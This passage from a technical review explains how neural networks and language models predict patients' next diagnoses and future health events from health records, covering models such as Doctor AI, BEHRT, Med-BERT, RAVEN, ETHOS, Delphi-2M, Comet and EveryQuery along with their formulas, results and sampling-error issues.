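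The network works through the visits in order and keeps a running summary of the patient, the hidden state, which is a list of 2,000 numbers. At each visit an embedding layer first turns the multi-hot vector into a much shorter one, as described in the previous section, and attaches the time since the last visit. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then combines this vector, xᵢ, with the state left by the previous visit, hᵢ₋₁:

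zᵢ = σ(W_z xᵢ + U_z hᵢ₋₁ + b_z)

rᵢ = σ(W_r xᵢ + U_r hᵢ₋₁ + b_r)

h̃ᵢ = tanh(W_h xᵢ + U_h (rᵢ ∘ hᵢ₋₁) + b_h)

hᵢ = zᵢ ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + (1 − zᵢ) ∘ h̃ᵢ

Training adjusts the parameters W, U and b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two lists position by position. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into a proposed new state, h̃. The update gate z then controls how much of the new state comes from the old state and how much from h̃. Suppose one position of the state holds 0.8 and the proposed value is −0.2. If z is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.70, which is close to the old one. If z is 0.1, the new value is −0.10. A position that tracks a lifelong disease could therefore hold its value through dozens of visits, while one that tracks an infection could change quickly.

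Two output layers use the state after visit i. One gives a score to each of the 1,778 categories, and the other estimates the time until the next visit, with negative values set to zero:

ŷᵢ₊₁ = softmax(W_code hᵢ + b_code)

d̂ᵢ₊₁ = max(w_time · hᵢ + b_time, 0)

The softmax function makes all the scores add up to one, which suits a task with one right answer. For a visit with three codes, the best the network can do is give each a score of about a third, so a score of 0.33 may represent near certainty. The scores can still be used to rank the codes, but they are not the separate probabilities that next-visit prediction is supposed to produce.

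Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the record. For one patient with n visits it is

L = Σ { −[yᵢ₊₁ log ŷᵢ₊₁ + (1 − yᵢ₊₁) log(1 − ŷᵢ₊₁)] + ½ (dᵢ₊₁ − d̂ᵢ₊₁)² }

where the sum runs over visits 1 to n−1, y is 1 for codes that clinicians recorded and 0 for the rest, and d is the actual time to the next visit on a logarithmic scale. The part in square brackets, summed over all codes, is the cross-entropy. It is small when recorded codes have high scores and grows steeply when a recorded code has a score near zero. Choi and colleagues went through the data of 85% of the patients 20 times, each time shifting the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, and tested on the other 15%.

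The trained network's 30 highest-ranked diagnosis categories included up to 79% of the true ones, but the network explained only about a quarter of the variation in the time between visits. Choi and colleagues doubt that records alone can predict this time much better, because it depends on things like money, transport and where people live.

Two of their experiments anticipated later work. In the first, they initialized the embedding layer with Skip-gram, which trains each code's embedding to predict the codes that occur near it in patients' records. This improved accuracy slightly. In the second, they took a network trained on Sutter's patients and continued training it on a small set of 2,290 intensive care patients. It did much better than a network trained on the small set alone, even though the two populations have little in common.

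### Attention and masked pretraining

In a recurrent network, information from the first visit can affect the prediction only if it remains in the state through every later update. Transformers have no running state and use an operation called attention to connect every code in the history directly to every other code. For each code, the network computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of one code with the keys of all the codes to get a score for each pair, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If a code's scores against three others are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The code's new representation is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its weight. A transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer and stacks the layers.

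In *BEHRT*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2020) applied the design to British general practice records with linked hospital data. They trained the network in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning, an approach taken from the language model BERT. In pretraining, they replaced 12% of the diagnoses in each history with a mask marker and another 1.5% with random diagnoses, and the network learned to recover the originals. This stage needs no outcome labels, so it can use every history in the dataset. In fine-tuning, they added an output layer for 301 conditions, picked a random point in each patient's history, and trained the network to predict the next visit from everything before that point. They pretrained on 1.6 million patients and fine-tuned on 699,000 for the next-visit task.

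In predicting the next visit, BEHRT had an average precision (nearly the same measure as AUPRC) of 0.462, compared with 0.382 for RETAIN, a recurrent network with attention, on the same data. For first onsets, BEHRT scored 0.216 and RETAIN 0.108. Li and colleagues computed these scores for each patient and then averaged them, so they are hard to compare with scores computed per disease.

The scores also depend heavily on the list of conditions. Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues (2026), in *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank*, trained the same design on the hospital records of about 200,000 British volunteers. With 43 broad disease groups, the larger of their two models reached an AUROC of 0.841 and an average precision of 0.375 for the next visit. With 9,217 ICD-10 codes, the AUROC rose to 0.953 but the average precision fell to 0.045. They also examined a weakness in the original procedure, which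 pretrained on all patients, including those later used as test cases. Keeping test patients out of pretraining lowered the larger model's AUROC by less than 0.01 on every task. The paper reports one much larger drop, from 0.858 to 0.634 for the small model at five years, but 0.634 is also that model's average precision in the same row, so the figure may be a copying error.

In *Med-BERT*, Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues (2021) pretrained a model on a far larger collection, about 20 million patients from more than 600 American hospitals and clinics, with a vocabulary of 82,000 ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. They added a second pretraining task, predicting whether the patient had ever stayed in hospital for more than seven days. Unlike Li and colleagues, they gave the model the order of the codes within a visit, because the billing staff at these hospitals list the most important diagnosis first. *Comparing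 natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction* later tested both designs with masking alone, because language researchers had found the extra task unnecessary.

Rasmy and colleagues fine-tuned Med-BERT to predict heart failure in people with diabetes, and separately to predict pancreatic cancer in the general patient population. They also trained an identical network without pretraining to isolate the benefit of pretraining.

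| Model (AUROC) | Heart failure | Pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.810 | 0.799 |
| Med-BERT's network without pretraining | 0.828 | 0.752 |
| Med-BERT with pretraining | 0.852 | 0.817 |

Without pretraining, the transformer performed worse than logistic regression on pancreatic cancer, probably because it has about 17 million parameters and memorised the training patients. Pretraining helped most when there were few patients. A GRU needed more than 10,000 patients to reach an AUROC of 0.75 on pancreatic cancer, while a GRU on top of Med-BERT needed about 1,000. But with fewer than 500 patients, logistic regression was still the best choice.

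### RAVEN: predicting the whole next visit

Masked pretraining teaches a network to fill gaps with the help of later visits, which are not available when it forecasts, so the network needs fine-tuning for every new task. Many newer models instead learn to predict the next token, as chat models do, and forecast by generating future events one at a time. This imposes an order that the codes within a visit do not have. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAVEN, a transformer that avoids both problems by learning to predict the next visit from the start.

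Gao and colleagues trained the model on the records of 1,288,242 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York who had at least two inpatient or outpatient visits between 2013 and 2023. The median patient had 21 visits, and one had 2,123. The vocabulary has 42,337 tokens for ICD-10 diagnoses, prescribed drugs, binned laboratory results, age bands and other demographic details. They assigned 70% of the patients to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing.

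RAVEN's attention rules let each token draw on every token in its own visit and in earlier visits, but not on those in later visits. In the example patient from the previous section, the three codes of the third visit (453.81, 788.5 and 790.01) can all draw on one another and on the first two visits. Tokens in the second visit can't draw on the third, because the network could then copy the answer during training. In an ordinary next-token model, 788.5 could draw on 453.81 but not the reverse, simply because a programmer listed 453.81 first.

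RAVEN ends each visit with a separator token and predicts the next visit from it. The other tokens in a visit share one position, the time since the patient's first visit, while the separator has the position of the next visit. If the visits fall on days 0, 90 and 450, the codes of the second visit have position 90 and the separator after them has position 450. The model can therefore learn that a visit after two weeks tends to bring different codes from one after a year. Doctor AI has to predict the date of the next visit, whereas RAVEN takes it as an input. In practice the date is unknown, so the user has to supply one, and the prediction applies if the patient comes in at about that time.

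At the separator, the network produces a score for each of the 42,337 tokens and converts each one separately into a number between 0 and 1. Several codes can therefore have high scores at once, which Doctor AI's softmax ruled out. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, which treats every token as its own yes-or-no question:

L = −Σₖ [Vₖ log Pₖ + (1 − Vₖ) log(1 − Pₖ)]

Here k runs over the vocabulary, Vₖ is 1 if token k occurs at the next visit and 0 otherwise, and Pₖ is the predicted probability that it occurs. A token that occurs adds 0.22 to the loss if its predicted probability was 0.8, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

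To save computing time, Gao and colleagues packed several patients into one sequence when training RAVEN. They tagged each patient's tokens with an identifier but let attention run between patients, which they suggest may give the network broader context. They tested RAVEN on one patient at a time, so it had no other patients' records to attend to.

To find the best network size, they also trained more than 80 models with between 0.69 million and 849 million parameters on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training patients, and stopped each one when its loss on the validation patients no longer improved. The best size was about 47 million parameters with up to half of the patients and 144 million with all of them. Larger networks began to memorise the training data. With the best size for each amount of data, going from 10% of the patients to all of them raised the average AUROC for seven diseases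 over five years from 0.723 to 0.752. Models beyond 144 million parameters did not improve these forecasts further. For a single hospital system, then, adding patients helps more than enlarging the model. Epic's Cosmos collection has over 200 times as many patients, so the best size there should also be larger.

### Reducing the weight of repeat events

Most codes at a typical visit are repeat events. Once a clinician has recorded hypertension, it comes back at nearly every visit, and a network can achieve a low loss by copying old codes forward. A patient on regular dialysis might contribute the same kidney code to the training data hundreds of times, while each first onset occurs once. Gao and colleagues therefore gave repeat events less weight. For every token that does occur at the next visit, they multiply its term in the loss by

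w = max(λᶜ, w_min)

The exponent c is the number of times the token has already appeared in the patient's history, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and w_min is a floor that keeps the weight from getting too close to 0. Tokens that do not occur keep a weight of 1. RAVEN's main version uses λ = 0.5. In the example patient, code 453.81 has already appeared twice before the third visit, so its weight there is 0.5² = 0.25. The new codes 788.5 and 790.01 have a weight of 0.5⁰ = 1. If 453.81 also appears at the fourth and fifth visits, its weight at the fifth is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. With a floor of 0.1, its weight would be 0.1 at the fifth visit and all later ones.

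The weighting changes what the network's scores mean, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a token has a true probability p of occurring, given the history, and the network gives it the score q. The average loss for this token is

−[w p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the score that minimises the loss:

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

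The weight therefore multiplies the odds, as discarding visits without the diagnosis did in the Stanford study, but it lowers them instead of raising them. The table shows the effect on a code with a true probability of 90%, using λ = 0.5 and no floor.

| Earlier appearances of the code | Weight | Score that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
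| 3 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.36 |

A chronic condition that is almost certain to return can thus rank below a new one with a 40% chance of appearing. Anyone using RAVEN to list the most probable codes at the next visit should first correct for this. In principle, this only requires dividing the odds of each score by the weight, which depends only on the history, λ and the floor.

A first onset has a weight of 1, so its ideal score is the same with or without the weighting. Any improvement must come from how a network of limited size divides its capacity, since all predictions share the same parameters and repeat events now influence them less. Weighting with λ = 0.5 raised the AUROC for first onsets within two years only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.780, averaged over seven diseases. Stronger weighting made more of the warnings arrive before the diagnosis but lowered accuracy over all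 events.

### Language models that take the history as text

Every model so far has to learn what the codes mean during training. A language model has already learned from ordinary text that metformin is a diabetes drug, and it can use that knowledge if the researcher writes out the history in words.

Ben Shoham and Rappoport (2024), in *CPLLM*, listed each patient's past diagnoses by name, added the name of a target disease, and trained a language model to answer 1 or 0 for whether the patient would be diagnosed with it. They used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and BioMedLM, a smaller model trained on biomedical text. To reduce computation, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Two of their tasks used MIMIC-IV to predict diagnoses at the next visit. For chronic kidney disease, the Llama version had an AUPRC of 0.340, compared with 0.334 for Med-BERT and 0.322 for logistic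 regression. For acute kidney failure, its AUPRC was 0.454, compared with 0.436 for RETAIN, the best of the older models.

These margins are narrow, and for chronic kidney disease the difference between CPLLM and Med-BERT was smaller than the uncertainty of either figure. Ben Shoham and Rappoport also pretrained their own copy of Med-BERT on MIMIC-IV, without the records of 20 million patients that made the original strong. CPLLM needs separate training for each disease, which took about a day on one graphics processor for the Llama version. At that rate, covering the 583 diagnoses in the Stanford study would take more than a year and a half on that processor.

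The alternative is to ask a language model for all the diagnoses at once. *ReLMem* (2026), for example, gives the model the completed visits in order, with the number of days between them, and has it return the complete set of diagnosis categories for the next visit as a plain list of names. The list has no probabilities, so a hospital cannot set a threshold or check the calibration.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) identify two further obstacles in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*. Language models split an ICD code into several fragments with little clinical meaning and must generate them one after another. The usual method of training models to reason also rewards each correct answer, so a model gets the same reward for finding one diagnosis five times as for finding five different ones. The researchers created compact new tokens for diseases and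 a reward for covering more of the true diagnoses.

In *EviCare*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found on MIMIC data that language models without such training mostly predicted diagnoses the patient already had, including short-term conditions unlikely to persist, and did badly on new ones. Networks trained on patient records did better on new diagnoses. When the researchers had such a network choose the candidate diagnoses and the language model pick among them, precision and accuracy rose by about 21% on average over either one alone, and by about 31% for new diagnoses.

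The other comparisons from 2026 concern single outcomes, such as death or readmission. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, tested Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MIMIC-IV. They tested it first with a prompt alone, then after two rounds of further training, one on unlabelled patient histories written as text and one on the outcome. In a control version, they replaced each code's description with its own new token and left everything else unchanged.

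| Model (AUROC) | Death in intensive care | Readmission to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompt only | 0.559 | 0.528 |
| Decision trees on code counts | 0.817 | 0.742 |
| Transformer trained on codes | 0.866 | 0.765 |
| Mistral after training, codes as new tokens | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| Mistral after training, history as text | 0.887 | 0.775 |

The model predicted barely better than chance when it was only prompted, but after training it outperformed all the others. Most of its advantage in predicting death came from the words describing each event, since a version that used new tokens instead did worse than a much smaller transformer. Swapping the descriptions among a patient's events also reduced accuracy considerably. The words made little difference in predicting readmission.

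Prompted models also did worse than trained models in other tests. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), prompted models with 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters performed far worse than every trained model, and instructing them to reason step by step lowered their AUROC further. Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN and MedGemma, a medical language model with 27 billion parameters, on the same disease forecasts, averaging 50 answers from MedGemma for each case. MedGemma's mean AUROC over two years was 0.659, compared with 0.780 for RAVEN.

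An exception is *MedJev* (2026), which describes a language model with extra training for medical decisions. Without any training on the hospital's own outcomes, the model predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for decision trees trained on those outcomes, a difference within the margin of error. Models trained on the hospital's outcomes were better at predicting several outcomes that depend on how a particular hospital operates. A plausible reason is that general medical knowledge includes what makes a patient likely to die but not how a given hospital manages its beds. The next visit's codes depend on the course of the disease and on local coding habits, so prompting is likely to miss part of what determines them.

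The named models in these tests have open weights and between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 are well ahead of them in general ability and might do better from a prompt, but these results are not enough to tell.

### What the trained weights reveal

These designs differ greatly in how much a person can learn by inspecting the trained model. In a logistic regression, each weight has an exact meaning. A weight of 0.7 on a past diagnosis of atrial fibrillation means that the diagnosis roughly doubles the predicted odds of the disease if all other inputs stay the same. The weights can still mislead when two inputs usually occur together, because training may split their combined effect between them arbitrarily.

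Mukherjee and colleagues argue that their random forests are transparent too, since anyone can follow a patient's path through each tree. This is true of a single tree, but a prediction averages many trees, and the researchers themselves summarised them with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For heart failure, the summary highlighted age, atrial fibrillation and tests for natriuretic peptides, which doctors use to diagnose the disease. A doctor who orders that test often already suspects heart failure, so the model partly learned how doctors behave and would predict worse in a clinic that seldom orders the test.

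The numbers in a neural network don't have individual meanings. Each of the 2,000 positions in Doctor AI's state depends on all the others at the previous visit, and none stands for a disease. RAVEN has 144 million parameters, about 43 million of them in its embedding table, which holds 1,024 numbers for each token. Gao and colleagues have published the code and weights, but not the patient records. Anyone can run RAVEN and inspect every number in it, but it is still a black box in the sense that nobody can trace why it gave a patient a high score for heart failure.

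A model can use and predict only the codes in its vocabulary. When Gao and colleagues applied RAVEN to records from Stanford, only 6,211 of the 11,598 diagnosis codes there had a counterpart in its vocabulary, and the matched codes accounted for 29% of the diagnosis events. A hospital can count its matched codes and events before running any predictions, both overall and for each patient group.

Embeddings can also be compared with medical knowledge. Li and colleagues took the 87 most common diseases in BEHRT and listed the ten others with the most similar embeddings for each. About 76% of these neighbours matched a clinical researcher's judgement. The embeddings of diseases specific to women were far from those of diseases specific to men, although the model never received the patient's sex. BEHRT had inferred sex from the diagnoses, and it later rarely predicted a disease specific to one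 sex for a patient of the other. A model can therefore learn an attribute that is left out of its inputs.

Attention weights show which past codes contributed to the representation of another code, but they are limited as an explanation of a model's predictions. For one patient, BEHRT strongly linked rheumatoid arthritis to joint and tendon disorders recorded much later. Li and colleagues caution that such links have no direction and do not show that one disease causes another. Rasmy and colleagues looked at all six layers of Med-BERT. The first two mostly connected codes within a visit or repeats of the same code, and the middle two contained some medically meaningful links. The last two, which are closest to the prediction, were diffuse and hard to interpret.

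A language model can also write out its reasons, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of EviCare over networks that return only scores. But in EviCare, the candidate diagnoses come from such a network, and the language model receives them along with information on which diseases tend to occur together. The reasons it writes make a plausible case for the candidates but don't show how the network arrived at them.

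A hospital can still test the model by varying the input and observing the output, even without access to the weights. Choi and colleagues did this with two invented patients, each with one diagnosis code repeated over 200 visits. For the patient with hypertension, Doctor AI's predictions soon settled on a specific set of likely next diagnoses. For the patient with Klinefelter syndrome, a rare chromosomal condition, the predictions stayed scattered and consisted mostly of diagnoses common in the whole population.

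## Predicting years ahead by simulating future events

RAVEN predicts the codes of a single visit. A clinic may instead want to know whether a patient will develop heart failure within two years, however many visits that involves. Since 2024, many researchers have approached such questions by simulation. They train a transformer to predict the next event in a record, use it to generate many possible futures for one patient, and count how many include the disease. *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer* contrasts this approach with pretraining a model and fine-tuning it for each outcome, as BEHRT and Med-BERT do. Simulation is called "zero-shot" because it needs no labelled examples of the outcome.

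### Next-event training and rollouts

The training is the same as for a chat model. The record becomes one long sequence of tokens, and at every position the model estimates the probability of each token in the vocabulary, given everything before it. For a patient with tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

Exactly one token comes next, so the probabilities of the possible tokens should add up to one. Softmax therefore suits this task, though it was a poor fit for Doctor AI's visits.

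To simulate a patient's future, a program feeds the patient's history to the trained model and draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities. It adds that token to the history and repeats the process until the event of interest appears or the time limit passes. Many vocabularies include tokens for intervals such as "3–6 months", so the simulated date advances along with the events. Guo et al. and Lee et al. found that time tokens slightly reduced accuracy, but neither team's tests involved simulation. A simulation needs a way to track time if it covers several years, but not if it ends at hospital discharge.

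The draws are random, so rollouts from the same history differ. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (2025) gives the usual Monte Carlo estimate of an event's probability, which is M/N if M of N rollouts contain the event. For example, if a program simulates 64 two-year futures for a patient with hypertension and diabetes, and 8 of them contain a heart failure code, the estimated risk of heart failure is 8/64, or 12.5%. If every rollout covers the full two years, the same 64 futures can also be used to estimate the risk of a stroke, the likely number of hospital admissions, and the chance that kidney disease comes before heart failure.

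### Sampling error

A second set of 64 rollouts would probably not contain exactly 8 cases of heart failure. If the model's underlying probability is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.125 × 0.875/64) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 percentage points. Another run could easily give 8% or 17%, and about 95% of runs would fall between 4% and 21%. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. More rollouts only bring the estimate closer to the model's own probability, which may itself be wrong.

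The problem is worse for rare diseases. The last column of the table shows the number of rollouts needed to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the probability.

| Model's probability | Standard error, 64 rollouts | Chance that no rollout contains the disease | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 4.1 points | 0.02% | 175 |
| 1% | 1.2 points | 53% | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 points | 94% | 24,975 |

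With 64 rollouts, about half the time a patient with a 0.1% risk and one with a 1% risk both score zero, and the scores then cannot rank them. Solo, McDermott and colleagues give a similar example in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026). For a disease that affects one patient in 10,000, 100 rollouts fail more than 90% of the time to give a patient at ten times the average risk a higher score than a patient at average risk.

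Researchers have used between 20 and 100 rollouts per patient. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, the paper on Epic's Curiosity models, reports that accuracy rose steadily with the number of rollouts and began to level off around 64. The number mattered most for predicting first diagnoses of uncommon diseases. Computing time is the main obstacle to using more rollouts. When Solo and colleagues reproduced an existing pipeline, generating the futures took more than 1,500 hours on an Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI.

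### Foresight and ETHOS

*Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2022) used the text of clinicians' notes. Software found the medical concepts, left out those that were ruled out or concerned someone other than the patient, and linked the rest to SNOMED CT, a detailed vocabulary of clinical terms. The data covered 811,336 patients from King's College Hospital in London, a London mental health trust and MIMIC-III. A forecast counted as correct if the predicted concept appeared within a set period, such as 30 days, because the exact order of concepts often depends on when someone wrote the note.

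When Foresight was given ten guesses at the next disorder, its precision was 68% at King's College Hospital, 76% at the mental health trust and 88% on MIMIC-III. The scoring made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. For example, if the next concept was a new disorder, the researchers considered only the model's forecasts of new disorders, although nobody would know in advance that a new disorder was coming. The model forecast recurring concepts much better than new ones. Kraljevic and colleagues advise against using Foresight for clinical decisions in its current form, because it learned from past practice, which may differ from current guidelines.

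Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, built ETHOS from the structured data in MIMIC-IV, which covers more than 200,000 patients and 400,000 hospital stays. They did not clean the data, even where a discharge date came before the admission date. They trained on 90% of the patients and simulated future events for the rest.

ETHOS predicted death in hospital at the time of admission with an AUROC of 0.921, and death in intensive care with 0.927. The best published result that Renc and colleagues found for intensive care was 0.918. For readmission to hospital, ETHOS reached 0.749, compared with 0.791 in earlier work. The earlier studies selected their patients differently, so these comparisons are only approximate. The AUROC estimates were least certain for small groups. For 174 patients with a brain haemorrhage, the AUROC for readmission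 to intensive care was 0.667, with a confidence interval from 0.402 to 0.839, which includes 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance.

ETHOS can make some predictions without simulating future events. In its training records, the token for a stay's billing group comes right after the discharge tokens, so the model's next-token probabilities at that point directly predict the group. Its top choice among 771 groups was correct for 84.8% of stays, compared with 52% for an earlier language model that used only the discharge notes.

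Renc and colleagues argue that simulated timelines are easy to understand because a clinician can read them event by event. But a timeline does not show why the model gave an event a high probability. *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* is the protocol for a study that will show participants risk graphs from ETHOS's successor. It notes that the reasoning behind the risk scores cannot be inspected directly.

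### Delphi-2M

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (*Nature*, 2025) describes a much smaller model, Delphi-2M, with 2.2 million parameters. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of British volunteers. Its vocabulary has 1,256 diagnoses, mostly three-character ICD-10 codes, plus death. Each diagnosis appears only once per person, at the age when it was first recorded, so the model forecasts only first onsets.

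Delphi-2M also predicts when the next event will happen. For each possible event i, it estimates a daily rate λᵢ and treats the events as competing to happen first:

P(next event is i) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

P(i happens within t days) = 1 − exp(−λᵢ t)

Suppose the rate for heart failure is 0.0001 per day and the rates of all other events add up to 0.0019. The average wait for the next event is then 1/0.002, or 500 days. The chance that the next event is heart failure is 5%, and the chance of heart failure within a year is 3.6%. The one-year figure assumes that the rate stays constant. People may go many years without a diagnosis while their risks rise with age, so Shmatko and colleagues added "no event" tokens at random ages, on average one every five years, to make the model update its rates.

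Among people of the same sex and similar age, the model's average AUROC across diagnoses was about 0.76, and it fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. For diabetes, a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted better than the model. The researchers then ran the unchanged model on the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark, where its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the equivalent British test. They calculated all these figures directly from the predicted rates, without simulating future events.

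In a separate test of simulation, Shmatko and colleagues gave the model the histories of about 63,600 people up to age 60 and generated one future for each. In the first simulated year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, falling to below 14% twenty years later. Predicting from age and sex alone gave 12–13%. This is a harsh test, because a single random future will often be wrong even when the probabilities are right. For the group as a whole, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. On this evidence, twenty-year simulations are more useful for estimating how much disease a population will have than for telling one person what to expect.

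The model also learned how UK Biobank collected its data. It predicted diseases found only in hospital records at rates that were on average ten times higher for people who already had a diagnosis from a hospital record. These people may be sicker, but the cohort also lacks hospital data for some participants and periods. *Clin-JEPA* (2026) notes that generative models of this kind forecast the record itself. A simulated heart failure code is therefore a prediction that someone will record heart failure.

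### Epic's models and the effect of scale

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* describes the largest of these projects and uses the name Comet for the Curiosity models. The data came from 118 million adults in Cosmos with at least two face-to-face encounters within two years, 90% of whom were used for training. Their records contain 115 billion events. The vocabulary has only 7,105 tokens because each ICD-10 code is split into up to three tokens, as in *TWICE*.

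The researchers first trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four fixed amounts of computation to find the size with the lowest loss at each. The best number of parameters grew with the computation to the power 0.520, and the best number of training tokens to the power 0.512. Both exponents are close to one half, so with four times the computation, the best model is about twice as large and trains on about twice as many tokens. The final models have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest went through its training data about a dozen times. Larger models were more accurate on most tasks, whereas RAVEN, with 1.3 million patients, stopped improving at 144 million parameters.

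For each task, the researchers compared Comet with the best of three kinds of purpose-built model: linear or logistic regression, decision trees and a transformer. These trained on up to 5 million patient histories per task. The results of the largest Comet model varied considerably by type of task:

| Prediction | Tasks where Comet had the higher AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complications of type 2 diabetes | Most |
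| Complications of high blood pressure | 5 of 10 |
| Complications of high cholesterol and related conditions | None |
| Acute episodes of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack | 4 of 5 |
| First onset of a disease within two years | 1 of 6 |

The researchers don't explain the cholesterol results. For first onsets, Comet had the higher AUPRC on all six diseases but the lower AUROC on five. Sampling error could produce this pattern, because with 60 rollouts many patients tie at zero, which lowers AUROC, while AUPRC depends mainly on the patients with the highest scores. The researchers also suspect these tasks need more rollouts. The test included about 5,000 patients, and fewer than 1.5% developed any given disease, so each result depends on fewer than about 75 cases.

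Comet was better at predicting readmission within 30 days, with an AUROC of 0.770 compared with 0.717. For most of the liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diseases tested, it also flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before their diagnosis. Some of these early warnings may reflect tests ordered by doctors who already suspected the disease, and the paper does not separate those warnings from the rest.

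### The SCOPE and REACH estimators

Counting rollouts discards information. At every step, the model computes a probability for heart failure, but the count reflects only whether the random draw selected it. Solo and colleagues propose two estimators that use these probabilities. One of them, SCOPE, is unrelated to the Stanford classifiers of the same name.

Suppose a rollout has four steps, at which the probabilities of heart failure are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, and the draw never selects it. Counting gives this rollout a 0. SCOPE adds the probabilities and gives 0.11. REACH calculates the chance that heart failure would have occurred at least once:

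1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 0.106

If the draw selects heart failure at the third step, counting gives 1. SCOPE stops adding probabilities there and gives 0.08. REACH goes back to the point just before heart failure, forbids that token, and generates the rest of the future without it, still recording how likely heart failure would have been at each step. Each method's final estimate is its average over all rollouts.

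All three methods have the same expected value. At a step where heart failure has probability p, counting adds 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of p, while SCOPE adds p directly. Solo and colleagues prove that the variance of REACH is never higher than that of counting or SCOPE. SCOPE has no such guarantee, and its sum for a single rollout can exceed 1 when an event stays likely for many steps.

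They tested the estimators on MIMIC-IV and on records from the University of Chicago's hospital. A transformer generated 100 futures per patient from the first 24 hours of each stay, and each method estimated the risk of up to 11 outcomes. The table shows how many generated tokens per patient each method needed on MIMIC-IV to keep its AUROC within 0.01 of that from counting outcomes across all 100 futures.

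| Outcome | Counting | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 30,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 33,000 | 36,000 | 26,000 |
| Death in hospital | 33,000 | 6,000 | 6,400 |
| Severe hypernatraemia (very high blood sodium) | 51,000 | 600 | 610 |

SCOPE and REACH reduced the number of tokens needed by a median factor of 2.5 to 3.4 compared with counting, depending on the method and hospital. The largest reductions, more than 80-fold, were for rare outcomes. Neither method improved on counting for admission to intensive care. Clinicians decide on these admissions, and earlier entries in the record usually indicate the decision, so the probability is already close to 0 or 1 when the admission would be recorded, leaving little variation for the estimators to smooth out.

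SCOPE can estimate any number of outcomes from the same set of futures with almost no extra computation. REACH has to regenerate part of some futures for each outcome, and with all 11 outcomes on MIMIC-IV it needed slightly more computation than counting. Both methods also need the outcome to be a single token. Heart failure covers many ICD codes, so researchers would have to add a "heart failure" token to the records before training. The savings are in the computation needed to extract the model's probability and do not measure how accurate that probability is. Solo and colleagues did not compare their model with other kinds of model.

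### Asking for a probability directly

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) predicts future events directly, without simulating them. The model receives a patient's history and a question in a fixed format, made up of a code and a time window. The window can end after a set time or at an event, as in "death before discharge". A question can also be conditional, as in "readmission within 30 days of discharge, given that the patient does not die in hospital". The model returns one probability in a single pass. Chandak and colleagues trained it on randomly generated questions, taking the answers from each patient's later record.

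EveryQuery, which has about 22 million parameters, was compared with a next-event model that has 102 million parameters and makes predictions by counting outcomes across 20 simulated futures. One model of each kind was trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Patients | Tasks where EveryQuery had the higher AUROC | Mean AUROC gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 240,000 | 100% of 38 | 14.3% |
| A large academic medical centre | 1.9 million | 94% of 100 | 12.7% |
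| NWICU (intensive care in Chicago) | 24,000 | 66.7% of 27 | 1.6%, not significant |

EveryQuery needed about 582 times less computation per question. Its advantage on the two larger datasets was greatest for rare events, where 20 rollouts are far too few for a useful estimate. Chandak and colleagues did not test SCOPE or REACH, methods that might have reduced EveryQuery's advantage. The next-event model could also handle at most 1,024 tokens, including up to 256 of history, so some of its simulations may have stopped before the end of a five-year window.

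Simulation predicted some common outcomes better than EveryQuery did. Among general outpatients at the academic medical centre, the simulations predicted emergency visits within a year with an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.728 for EveryQuery, and outpatient visits with an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.543. EveryQuery was better at predicting death within one year and within five years.

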